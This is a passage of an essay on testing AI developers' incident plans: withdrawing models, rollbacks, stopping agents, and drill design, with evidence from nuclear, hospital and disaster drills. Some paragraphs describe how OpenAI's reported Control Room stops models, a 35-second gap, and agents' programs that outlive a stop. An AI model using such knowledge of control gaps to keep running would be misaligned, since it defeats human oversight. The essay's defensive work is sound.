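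A rollback needs a similar check, because the withdrawn model may stay in use after the developer changes the default. Customers may have fine-tuned their own versions of it, and long conversations may continue on the servers where they started. The drill should time the rollback until the last of these has stopped.

Stopping agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, requires more than closing an account. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI has built into its research infrastructure to stop them. Each research task has its own identifier. The software running a model requests permission from Control Room before returning an answer, and Control Room denies it if the task has been stopped. Another model monitors the training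 of frontier models and can also trigger a stop. A model may keep generating for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop it, because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI says it's working to reduce this delay to zero.

Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than the hours the earlier links are likely to take, but it can still matter. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, an average of more than $4 million every 35 seconds. A model may also have started a program on another machine that could keep running after the model stops generating. To test for this, engineers can have a harmless agent start a small program that sends the time to an outside server every second. They then order a stop and check the last timestamp the server received.

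If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until the service recovers. That seems right for research, where an interruption mostly causes delays. With a released model, the same design would cut off every hospital and pharmacy using the model whenever the control system failed. A developer extending such a system to customers would need to decide which customers should keep access during such a failure, and then drill it.

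OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a long-running model that can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue the work if the alarm is false. The user is well placed to understand the task but also wants it finished. Drill organisers could trigger a realistic alarm in some sessions and count how many users click to continue without reading it.

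Copies on other companies' computers are harder to reach. Most large AI services run on machines owned by cloud providers, and some partners may hold the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who has access and where each model runs. They also recommend sharing a playbook with the cloud providers that covers each side's responsibilities, what actions each can take and when each must inform the other.

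The playbook should also cover how a cloud provider verifies an order to stop. Without verification, an impostor could shut down a rival's product with a phone call, but strict identity checks at 3 a.m. might delay a real withdrawal by an hour. In a drill, the developer can place the call, time the provider's checks and stop a test copy. For a full withdrawal, a simple program can send a harmless request to every known copy once a minute, and the incident response isn't over until all of them reject the request.

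Engineers also have to preserve the logs, which show who used the dangerous ability and what they received. Switching off a machine can erase an agent's working memory, and routine deletion may destroy older records during the investigation. Decommissioning, the most drastic correction in O'Brien and colleagues' list, can include destroying the data associated with a model. At four harmful uses an hour, taking ten minutes to copy the records first would allow less than one more use on average, which is probably worth it. The delay clearly isn't justified while an agent is attacking a power company.

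Security staff may want to wait much longer. O'Brien and colleagues note that it's sometimes useful to keep attackers from learning that they've been noticed, so that the company can study who they are and how to keep them out. A drill can have the security team ask for another day of watching and record who weighs this request against the added exposure. Afterwards, an analyst who took no part can try to reconstruct the events from the preserved logs. Any gaps in her reconstruction would probably also occur after a real incident.

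### Telling outsiders and restoring the model

O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting customers in advance, so that those who use the model for safety-critical work are told first. An email or a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers, but a hospital needs a call to someone who can start its backup. The company also has to meet its legal deadlines and may need to warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness. Warning them can be awkward, because the company has to give a competitor details of an embarrassing fault. The software industry handles this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which affected companies hear about a flaw before the public does. In a drill, the organisers can ask staff to draft the warning, then give the draft to a hacker outside the response team, who tries to work out the attack from it.

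Restoration probably needs a separate session some days later, when staff have had time to produce a repair. The July 2026 post on long-running models describes a sensible sequence. OpenAI paused access to an internal model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't captured, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The drill's organisers can check whether anyone runs the original attack against the repaired model, and whether anyone tests if the repair has introduced new faults.

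It should also be clear who approves a withdrawn model's return to use. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. A product manager could argue that a withdrawn model that has already passed these reviews doesn't need another, and staff should settle that argument in a drill.

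Switching the model back on can also cause an outage. OpenAI reported that, in one incident, a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several models' computers out of service, causing a disruption of about 30 minutes. Customers' software could cause a similar surge after a withdrawal by resending every failed request, so engineers should practise restoring the model to a few customers at a time.

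## Telling an informative drill from a ceremonial one

Staff may complete every step of a drill, from the first sign of an incident to the model's return to service. This should reassure the company less if they would have done so even with a bad plan.

A drill is informative to the extent that a sound plan, one that would work in most real incidents, would be likely to pass it and a faulty plan would be likely to fail. Almost any plan passes a ceremonial drill, so nobody learns much from the result.

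### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, puts a number on this:

P(sound | pass) = P(sound) × P(pass | sound) / P(pass)

P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass across sound and faulty plans. The figures that follow are invented. A company's managers are 70% confident that their plan is sound, and they hold an afternoon-long scripted drill whose scenario everybody has read. Sound plans pass it 95% of the time and faulty ones 85%. P(pass) is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92. A pass raises the managers' confidence to 0.665 / 0.92, or about 72%, a gain of about two percentage points.

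In a demanding drill, sound plans pass 85% of the time and faulty ones only 25%. A pass raises confidence that the plan is sound from 70% to about 89% (0.595 / 0.67).

| | Scripted drill | Demanding drill |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans that pass | 95% | 85% |
| Faulty plans that pass | 85% | 25% |
| Overall chance of a pass | 92% | 67% |
| Confidence after a pass | 72% | 89% |
| Confidence after a failure | 44% | 32% |

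A quick way to compare two drills is to divide, for each one, the share of sound plans that pass by the share of faulty plans that pass. Each pass multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by this ratio, which is 3.4 for the demanding drill and about 1.12 for the scripted one. A company would therefore need about eleven scripted passes to match one demanding pass, assuming each repeat adds new evidence. Repeating the same script mostly adds none.

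The demanding drill fails three times as many sound plans, but that seems worth accepting. When a sound plan fails, staff may spend a few days looking for a fault that isn't there, whereas a faulty plan that passes stays in use.

Nobody knows these rates for a real drill, but organisers can estimate how often a faulty plan would pass by planting faults in it, much as software engineers insert bugs to check whether their tests catch them. They might give participants a copy of the plan with a phone number for the cloud provider that no longer works, or with a step missing from the rollback procedure. The organisers must destroy that copy afterwards. If participants finish the drill without noticing four out of five planted faults, a pass is weak evidence that the plan works. A quicker check is to ask the organisers beforehand which fault in the plan would make staff fail the drill. If they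 can't name one, they probably haven't designed a drill that tests the plan.

A run of passes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a plan fails a fraction f of the time and the drills are independent, it passes three in a row with probability (1 − f)³. Setting this equal to 5% gives f = 63%, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, so three passes can't by themselves rule out a plan that fails more than half the time. Bringing the bound below 10% would take 29 passes in a row.

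Developers won't hold 29 full drills on the same plan, so they should repeat only simple tests, such as calls to duty officers, and make their few full drills demanding. The bound also holds only if the drills are a fair sample of real incidents, and they won't be if the developer picked scenarios it expected to handle.

### The marks of a ceremonial drill

Several features of a drill make it easier for a faulty plan to pass, and an outsider can check most of them without knowing the scenario.

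| Informative drill | Ceremonial version | How a faulty plan gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers fix the criteria beforehand | Participants agree afterwards that it went well | Observers adjust the standard to fit what staff did |
| Staff don't know the date or the scenario | Staff receive both a week ahead | Staff repair the plan for one day |
| The real decision-makers take part | A deputy plays the chief executive | The deputy agrees to a withdrawal that the real one would refuse |
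| Observers don't report to the people they observe | The head of safety's own staff grade her | They leave out the forty minutes in which she couldn't decide |
| Somebody is missing or something is broken | Everyone answers and every tool works | Staff never need the backup |
| Failing carries no penalty | Managers count failures in staff reviews | Participants hide faults, and organisers make the next drill easier |

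Organisers can make a drill too hard to be informative. If they remove five key people, the chat system and the backup at once, perhaps 5% of sound plans and 2% of faulty ones would pass. A failure would then lower confidence that the plan is sound from 70% to only about 69%. A pass would be good evidence that the plan is sound, but passes would be very rare.

Exemption from penalties should also have a limit, because a company that never penalises anything to do with drills gives staff no reason to fix the problems they find. A company could excuse a safety officer who failed to reach the chief executive during a drill, but still hold a manager responsible for missing the deadline to fix the contact list.

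### Plans that exist to reassure

Companies may hold ceremonial drills because they want reassurance. The sociologist Lee Clarke makes a similar argument about plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examines plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a meltdown and cleaning up giant oil spills. The planners had little or no experience of such events, yet they presented the plans as promises they could keep. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". According to the publisher's summary, they had no chance of succeeding but served organisations and the public as symbols of control.

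The idea came from a research trip to Valdez, the Alaskan town where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke recalls discovering that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

Clarke and Perrow, writing about the Shoreham nuclear power station, argue that organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others. They think this helps explain why organisations that run high-risk technology learn so little. An AI developer's executives might likewise release a model they would otherwise have held back, because they believe they could withdraw it within an hour.

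Clarke chose extreme cases, while an AI developer's plan mixes promises that can be tested with ones that can't. No company can rehearse getting a pathogen design back from the people who have downloaded it, so a promise to contain that harm could easily be a fantasy. But engineers can already use a duplicate system to test a promise to withdraw a model within an hour. A demanding drill would provide evidence for that promise. A scripted drill would make the fantasy more convincing, because the company could say that it rehearses its plan every year.

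An easy drill can still train people, even if it shows nothing about the plan. Suppose that a fifth of faulty plans are faulty only because staff don't know them, and that a scripted drill fixes this. The drill would raise the chance that the plan works from 70% to 76%, a larger gain than the two points of confidence from passing. But training can't fix faults such as a disconnected phone number, and it helps only if the drill teaches the right thing, which US nuclear plants found difficult.

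### Predictable scenarios at nuclear plants

In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduced how often power plants must hold emergency drills, from every year to every two years. One objector predicted that preparedness would degrade and that smaller drills in between wouldn't make up for the loss, but the NRC (1996) disagreed.

NRC inspectors watch how the plant responds, while FEMA evaluates the state and local authorities. Plants design the scenarios with those authorities, so that staff can demonstrate every important function in a form that inspectors can easily assess. After many rounds of this, as the NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) explains, almost every scenario had the same features:

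- Staff could not stop the accident before radiation escaped.
- Radiation escaped only after the plant had declared a General Emergency, the highest of four levels.
- The emergency rose through the levels one at a time.
- The escape ended before the drill did.

An operator who has been through a few of these drills knows, when she declares the second level, that the third is coming. She can get the form ready, and she'll declare the third level on time even if the plan gives her no workable way to recognise it from her instruments, so a faulty plan passes the drill.

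The NRC's commissioners called this "negative training", because staff were also learning to expect a sequence that real accidents were unlikely to follow. In 2006 they asked for scenarios ranging from a large release of radiation to little or none. The 2011 rule requires plants to include attacks on the site and a wider range of challenges. The NRC had considered leaving the changes to voluntary programmes, but it couldn't have made those permanent or consistent across all plants.

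A predictable drill can look rigorous. In 2003, during a dispute over the Indian Point plant near New York, the NRC defended its drills by saying that they had "invariably" included large radioactive releases soon after the start. Eight years later it listed the inevitable large release among the drills' faults. A large release does test whether enough people and equipment are available, but staff who know it is coming don't have to work out what is happening.

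The NRC also found 13 real emergencies between 2000 and 2009 that plants declared too late or not at all, while plants kept reporting high scores for the same task in drills. None of these events required measures to protect the public. The NRC suggested that the lack of a firm deadline in the regulations may have been the cause. It gives no total for the emergencies that plants declared properly, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with the drill scores. Still, failures in real emergencies alongside high drill scores are what one would expect if drills had become easier than real events.

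Under the NRC's guidance, plants had 15 minutes as a reasonable goal for classifying an emergency once the indications were available, but they could not use that time to avoid declaring an emergency by fixing the problem first. An engineer at an AI developer will be similarly tempted to patch a filter quickly and report nothing. An observer should fail that response even when the patch works, because nobody else has had a chance to judge how serious the finding was.

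### How the grading works, and its critics

An NRC document describes the score that plants report, which is the percentage of "opportunities" in which staff were both on time and accurate. An opportunity arises each time staff must classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective action for the public. Plants have to count real emergencies and officially evaluated drills, and they may add other simulated events that they formally assess. They can't remove an opportunity because staff did badly. The NRC sorts performance indicators into colour bands. Green means that performance is acceptable and fully meets the objectives, according to the NRC inspection manual.

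AI developers should copy the rule that bars plants from deleting their failures, but the rule doesn't stop a plant from diluting those failures with easy successes. If staff succeed in four of eight opportunities in evaluated drills and in all 92 in easy practice sessions, the plant scores 96%, even though its staff failed half the time when outsiders were watching.

Another criticism, made in a paper in the NRC's files, is that the score gives equal weight to every entry on the standard form a plant uses to tell the authorities about an emergency. One wrong entry makes the whole opportunity a failure, even if that entry plays no part in deciding how to protect the public. The objection seems right, because a strict rule about trivial entries fails sound plans for clerical slips, and staff will spend their practice time filling in forms. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to give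 a misspelt model name in a customer notice the same weight as failing to withdraw the model from one of the cloud providers.

An earlier complaint about compliance came from James Witt, a former head of FEMA, who reviewed the Indian Point evacuation plans for New York's governor in 2003. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Plants Slammed for No Terror Planning* reports his conclusion that the plans aimed to satisfy regulations rather than protect people. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2003), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, FEMA disputed some of his points but found several worth considering, and the NRC thought Witt's draft report gave undue weight to terrorism.

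The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, has proposed replacing the percentage with a count of failures for newer reactors. *Request for NRC Staff Feedback on Proposed Metrics for a Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness Program* (Young, 2023) proposes that a plant attempt each objective at least twice in two years. Objectives would be grouped, typically in pairs, and a group would be rated green with at most one failure and yellow with two or more. Participants would have to actually make the decisions during the drill, and organisers could not simulate an action if doing so would raise doubt about whether staff could perform it.

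A modest number of attempts can be quite informative even if a failure is allowed, provided that each attempt is difficult. With two objectives and four attempts, a plant that fails 10% of attempts would be green about 95% of the time, and a plant that fails half of them would be green about 31% of the time. The ratio is roughly 3, close to that of the demanding drill in the table above.

A regulator can also draw the wrong conclusion from good results. In 2026 the NRC announced changes that it estimates will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. It argued that some inspections produced very few findings and that plants had strong practices in areas including emergency preparedness. Few findings could mean that plants are in good order or that the inspections miss faults. To tell which, the NRC would need to know how often its inspectors catch faults that exist. One NRC employee offered some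 evidence, telling CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, 2026).

### Who should run the test

Nuclear plants test their guards separately, in force-on-force drills. A mock attack team, armed with something like laser-tag equipment, tries to "destroy" enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants this way, and the attackers had succeeded at 27 of them (Lyman 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). The plants had strengthened their security before the tests, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that the guards would do well on an ordinary day, but a failure is strong evidence that they wouldn't.

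Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who has long campaigned for stricter rules, writes that the results embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it in the summer of 1998. Staff who disagreed leaked their concerns to the press, and Lyman reports that the publicity forced the agency to bring the drills back. The industry then proposed that plants run their own drills while the NRC observed.

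In April 2026 the commissioners approved something close to that. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that after 2028, plants will lead the drills. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, but the plant will have some say in the planning and in how the attackers break in. The agency will also stop labelling the outcome "effective" or "ineffective".

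Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, gave two reasons. Plant staff can make the attack more realistic because they know their buildings, and without the labels both sides can concentrate on learning instead of on who won. Lyman told the Bangor Daily News (2026) that the result would be a "dog-and-pony show". He also doubts that the new arrangement will satisfy a congressional requirement to limit conflicts of interest. *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (Gardner, 2026) reports the NRC's answer that a programme focused on training instead of on passing and failing has much less of a conflict to begin with.

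Groom's argument about the labels is reasonable, because guards with nothing to lose will be more willing to try an uncertain tactic or admit a mistake. But the conflict remains even without the labels, because a plant that finds a hole in its fence still has to pay for the repair, and the regulator is watching. Whoever plans the break-in could, without meaning to cheat, choose a route that the guards know well. And if nobody records whether the attackers reached the target, an outsider can't tell a strong plant from a weak one.

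An AI developer's own engineers know which systems are fragile, so they should help write the injects. Someone from outside could choose which part of the plan to test, as the NRC chooses the target. The observers could record whether the restriction took effect by the deadline, without grading the people involved.

### The after-action report

An after-action report records what a drill found and assigns each repair an owner and a deadline. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) applies Clarke's term "fantasy documents" to the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters. Birkland argues that these reports are often written to prove that someone in authority has acted, and that it is hard to test whether anyone learned anything. Disasters are rare, so years may pass before a similar one shows whether a repair worked.

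Within weeks of a drill, the company can check whether it was informative or ceremonial. In the drill at Larkfield, the fictional developer, staff couldn't find out who was allowed to act for the absent chief executive. Two reports on the drill might describe this problem quite differently.

| | Ceremonial entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Communication with senior leaders could improve | At 20:30 nobody could name the designee; staff reached one at 23:10, after the 22:00 deadline |
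| Cause | None given | The memo named a finance director who had left |
| Repair | Raise awareness of the plan | Name two designees by job title, with a rota |
| Owner | All teams | The general counsel |
| Deadline | Ongoing | 14 days |
| Check | None | An unannounced call on a Saturday night reaches a designee within 15 minutes |

Staff then repeat the part that failed. Under Young's proposal, a plant whose indicator turns yellow would have 90 days to show that its corrections work, and could do so with a small drill limited to those objectives. Repeating only the failed part is sensible, because staff can check whether a phone rings without rerunning the whole Larkfield drill. But the details should change, or staff may pass because they remember the answer, for example if the chief executive is on the same flight again.

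Ninety days may be too long to leave some faults unfixed. A company with a 10% chance each year of needing to withdraw a model urgently has about a 2.5% chance of needing to in any 90-day period. The company could set the deadline for each fix by asking what would happen if the incident came tomorrow. A wrong phone number should take an hour to correct, but a rollback that doesn't work may take months, and the company would meanwhile need a cruder substitute, such as cutting off the whole service.

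Organisations sometimes record a drill's findings and do nothing about them, so somebody should also check the fixes the company has marked complete. Under the inspection procedures that the NRC (2026) reissued in July, inspectors are expected to spend roughly 10 to 15% of their effort on whether plants find and resolve their own problems. The procedures also contain new guidance on reviewing FEMA's after-action reports. An auditor at an AI developer could pick a few completed fixes at random and test them, starting with a call to the designee.

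### Who sees the results

The observers should report overdue repairs and any failures that involve the chief executive directly to the board, because the chief executive is one of the people they observed. Directors should also ask how the drill was designed. If they know only that the company passed, they could easily mistake a two-point gain in confidence for a nineteen-point one.

A company could show auditors and regulators the full report in confidence, including the observers' notes and the timed list of injects. These documents would be useful to an attacker because they describe which alarms staff missed and which copies of a model survived a shutdown. Along with the date of the drill and the deployment corrections practised, the company could also publish some less sensitive facts, such as how much notice staff had, how many faults they found and how many repairs are late.

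Publishing a grade is riskier. On the invented figures, companies fail a demanding drill 33% of the time and a scripted one 8% of the time. A company that must publish its grade can therefore cut its risk of reporting a failure by three quarters if it makes the drill easy. Readers who see only "passed" can't tell which kind of drill the company held. If half of all companies held scripted drills and half demanding ones, a reader's confidence in a company that passed should rise from 70% to about 79%. As more companies chose scripted drills, that confidence would fall towards 72%.

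According to Lyman, embarrassing results gave the nuclear industry a reason to end the security drills, and press coverage then saved them. Officials can also use a passing result to reassure the public. In a 2003 letter about Indian Point, the NRC cited a drill there as a sign of a strong defence, but also described the purpose of such drills as finding deficiencies. News 12 reported that federal officials issued a public report card within days of another drill at the plant and mentioned only minor problems. The plant's opponents objected to the scenarios, and a grade was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought the test was too easy.

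It therefore seems better for an AI developer to publish how it designed the drill and which faults staff have repaired, and leave the overall grade to the board and outside reviewers. A count of faults can mislead too, since a company can pad it with trivial ones or avoid finding serious ones. But a company that reports twelve faults and eleven repairs at least gives its critics something to ask about. If a fault could help an attacker, the company can wait until it is repaired before describing it.

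A developer should also publish how many drills it held. A company with a faulty plan has only a 25% chance of passing any one demanding drill, but a 68% chance of passing at least one of four different drills. If readers know that a company holds four drills and announces only a success, one announced pass should leave them about 77% confident in the plan, instead of the 89% that would be justified if it had held only one.

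## Evidence from other fields that drills find faults

Hospitals and public health agencies have good evidence that their drills find faults, and many participants report feeling better prepared afterwards. There is much less evidence that drills improve the response to a later real emergency. Two disasters show that finding a fault does little good if nobody fixes it in time.

### Actors in the waiting room

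*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports the results of 95 unannounced drills at 49 New York City hospitals between December 2015 and May 2016. Actors walked into emergency departments and reported a recent fever. Some had a fake measles rash and said they had been to Europe. Others described a cough or similar symptoms after a trip to the Middle East, which suggested MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. Only one hospital the city invited declined to take part.

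At most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill, and one of them brought in an evaluator, who watched and recorded times. Staff passed if they gave the actor a mask and isolated him. They failed if he waited more than 30 minutes without an initial assessment.

Staff passed 78% of the drills, and 39% of the hospitals failed at least one. Chance would produce the second figure if all the hospitals were equally good. Each hospital had about two drills, and with a 78% pass rate the chance of failing at least one of two is 1 − 0.78², or 39%. Two drills are too few to show whether a hospital that failed one is weaker than the others.

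The drills were more useful for finding specific faults. When staff asked about recent travel, they masked and isolated the actor 88% of the time, compared with 21% when they didn't ask. Asking may not have caused the difference, since staff who remember to ask may be more alert, but a missing question is easy to fix. Some staff were also unsure whether travel to Europe counted as a risk. Even when staff isolated the actor, they wore the recommended protective equipment only 74% of the time, which means many of the passes also contained a fault.

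The median time from arrival to isolation was 8.5 minutes, but this excludes the actors whom staff never isolated, so it makes the hospitals look faster than they were. An AI developer that timed only its successful withdrawals would overstate its speed in the same way.

A pass rate also depends heavily on what counts as a pass. In *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, Ali and Williams (2019) report that staff at 41 community health centres in the same city passed 49 of 50 drills. But those staff could pass by either giving the actor a mask or referring him to the medical team as a possible infection risk. The hospitals would have passed 88% of their drills if giving a mask had been enough.

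### A scenario that the screening questions missed

In the first half of 2026, actors posing as patients visited 69 emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. Each played a man with a fever, a cough and one pink eye who hadn't travelled but had tried to rescue a duck in Central Park. If anyone asked about contact with sick people, the actor replied, "Does a sick bird count?" Staff were supposed to suspect avian influenza. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff passed 60% of the 73 drills.

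Emergency departments, which took part in both sets of drills, did worse than in 2016:

| In emergency departments | Measles or MERS, 2015–16 (95 drills) | Avian influenza, 2026 (42 drills) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked about travel | 85% | 83% |
| Staff gave the actor a mask | 88% | 86% |
| Staff isolated the actor | 80% | 57% |
| Staff did both and passed | 78% | 55% |

Staff asked about travel almost as often as before, although the answer couldn't help them this time. They asked about sick or dead animals at the initial assessment in only 7 of the 73 drills. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that facilities had designed their screening for other respiratory diseases or for diseases that travellers bring in, and hadn't fully adapted it to a disease that spreads from local animals.

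The lower pass rate doesn't prove that hospitals have become worse. The 2026 drills included hospitals outside the city, and some failures may be due to the building rather than the staff. Emergency departments put 14 of the 42 actors in curtained cubicles and six in hallways, perhaps because no room was free.

The urgent care centres had the opposite problem. They isolated the actor in a private room in all 12 of their drills, although nobody at the initial assessment had asked any of the actors about birds. A clinic that puts every patient in a private room will meet the isolation half of the standard whether or not its staff recognise the danger.

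### Hidden hazards in working departments

Hospital teams also rehearse emergencies in the rooms where they treat patients, partly to look for latent safety threats, which are conditions that could harm a patient but haven't yet, such as missing equipment. In a 2013 study in BMJ Quality and Safety, Patterson and colleagues held 90 such drills in a city emergency department over 12 months. They found one hazard for every 1.2 drills, or about 75 in all, according to *Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department*, a study from a teaching hospital in Nepal.

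The Nepalese team found 366 hazards in its drills, or 10.45 per drill, more than twelve times Patterson's rate. The Nepalese department may have had more hazards, but the two teams probably also differed in what they counted. AI developers can't usefully compare how many faults their drills find unless they count faults in the same way.

Drills seem to reveal more when they are held in the real workplace. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings* reviews 16 studies, 11 of which ran simulations in the workplace instead of a training centre. The review argues that observers in the workplace can see how a team delivers care, whereas elsewhere they have to guess. Google ran its simulated earthquake on live systems, which gave it the same advantage.

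These studies don't show how many of the hazards an ordinary inspection would have found. Several of the hospital studies listed in *GENESISS 2*, a review of drills in working departments, were observational, and measuring this requires a comparison group. But if staff discover during a drill that a piece of equipment is missing, no control group is needed to confirm it. The evidence that drills find faults is therefore fairly strong, even though the study designs are simple.

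### Participants' confidence

Organisers can easily collect evidence about confidence by handing out a questionnaire at the end of the day. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes tabletop drills in four countries. More than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. In the Nepalese hospital, 92% of respondents said the drill had developed their teamwork. Vykopal and colleagues also used questionnaires to judge their cybersecurity drills.

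Questionnaires are useful for improving a drill, since participants know whether the instructions confused them. But participants often can't see the plan's faults, so their answers are poor evidence about the plan.

Participants don't always rate drills highly for finding faults. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in drills in Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their lowest ratings to how well the drills identified key gaps. The drills may have missed the gaps, or they may have exposed gaps that participants didn't notice. An observer with a list of planted faults could determine which of these happened.

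Research on health emergency drills uses far more than questionnaires, but much of it describes a drill without measuring its effects. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* screened 353 search results, plus 86 studies from a 2017 scoping review (a broad survey of the literature) by Skryabina and colleagues, and only 15 studies met its criteria. The review's aim was to find lessons relevant to public health agencies, so it may have left out good studies of other kinds. One of the 15 draws its lessons from 31 tabletop drills, using participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports, which are fairly typical of the evidence organisers have.

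### Performance in a real emergency

The most important outcome, a better response to a real emergency, is also the hardest to study because large emergencies are too rare for the usual statistical methods. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports that the United States spent well over $20 billion on health security from 2002 onwards. Researchers still had many anecdotes of better disaster responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes.

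Suppose, for illustration, that drills raise the share of emergencies that organisations handle well from 60% to 75%, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 150 emergencies at organisations that hold drills and 150 at organisations that don't. If the AI industry had ten comparable emergencies a year, collecting these 300 would take thirty years.

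Even data from 300 emergencies might be misleading, because well-run organisations probably hold more drills and would respond better even without them. A successful repair can also prevent an emergency, which then never appears in the data.

*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that some countries that held joint drills said the drills had improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. But the countries were judging themselves and couldn't know how they would have done without the drills.

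Hospitals can gather better evidence when the emergency is common. The Nepalese study describes work by Miller and colleagues (2012), who observed trauma teams treating real patients before and after a programme of drills. The teams improved on 12 of 14 measures of skills such as communication, but only the improvement in communication was statistically significant. If nothing had changed and the 14 measures were independent, at least one would still look significant about half the time. The number of measures that improved is somewhat better evidence, though a team is likely to do well or badly on several at once.

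In another 2013 study, Patterson and colleagues trained staff of a children's emergency department in a simulation centre. *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training* reports that serious safety events fell significantly. This is some evidence that practice helps people in real cases, but it comes from events that a busy hospital sees repeatedly.

For rare events, much of a drill's value must come from fixing the faults it finds. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* claims only that finding gaps could drive improvement. Any improvement depends on what people do after the drill.

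### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, up to 300 local, state and federal officials spent eight days in Louisiana planning the response to a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded most of the city and killed up to 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina hit the same coast thirteen months later.

Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate's investigation, listed problems that the drill had predicted, including overcrowded shelters without enough food and water, blocked highways, and hospitals running out of generator fuel. Her account is in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of its hearing on the drill.

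Louisiana had asked FEMA for the drill in August 2000, after a near miss from another hurricane in 1998. In the spring of 2001, FEMA's new director visited New Orleans and was surprised to learn that there was no federal plan for a catastrophic hurricane there, according to the Senate report's chapter on Hurricane Pam. The drill did not take place until three years later.

FEMA also reduced the funding, and Louisiana responded by cutting evacuation before the storm and a breach in the levees from the scenario. Leaving out the breach may have mattered less than it seems, because the scenario already put up to 20 feet of water in the city. Leaving out evacuation was more serious. The scenario stated that more than a million people had left, so officials didn't have to work out how to move those who couldn't leave by themselves. Collins asked whether this had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana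 had evacuation under control. The Senate's final report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that Louisiana should have given more thought to filling the funding gap itself.

The July 2004 session was supposed to begin a longer planning process, but the organisers postponed a follow-up planned for that September. The critical workshops didn't resume until late July 2005, about a month before Katrina, and the workshops produced no further planning documents in time for the storm.

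The drill did help in some ways. The Louisiana National Guard used the drill's lessons on distributing food and water, and the state health department used its ideas for assessing people after their rescue. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that state and local officials defended the drill on these grounds. Two days before Katrina reached land, FEMA warned in a briefing that the storm would exceed the drill's projections. Officials understood the danger by then, but it was too late to finish the plan.

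### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the United Kingdom's government, health service, local agencies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day drill for an influenza pandemic. Participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 additional deaths.

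The drill's report contained 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals and social care couldn't expand quickly enough, and participants relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of opening the plans.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes what happened next. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic planning in February 2017, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the drill's main conclusion, and the committee never met again. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, but its plan left out several matters the ministers had raised, including more radical ways to stop transmission. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without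 a deal.

In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he found the board's existence "reassuring". A minister reassured in this way has little reason to ask how many of the lessons the board has completed.

Former ministers argued in partial defence that preparing to leave the European Union had brought in about 15,000 extra staff, whom the government could move to the pandemic response, and had increased stocks of critical medicines. The Inquiry acknowledged these benefits but pointed out that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway.

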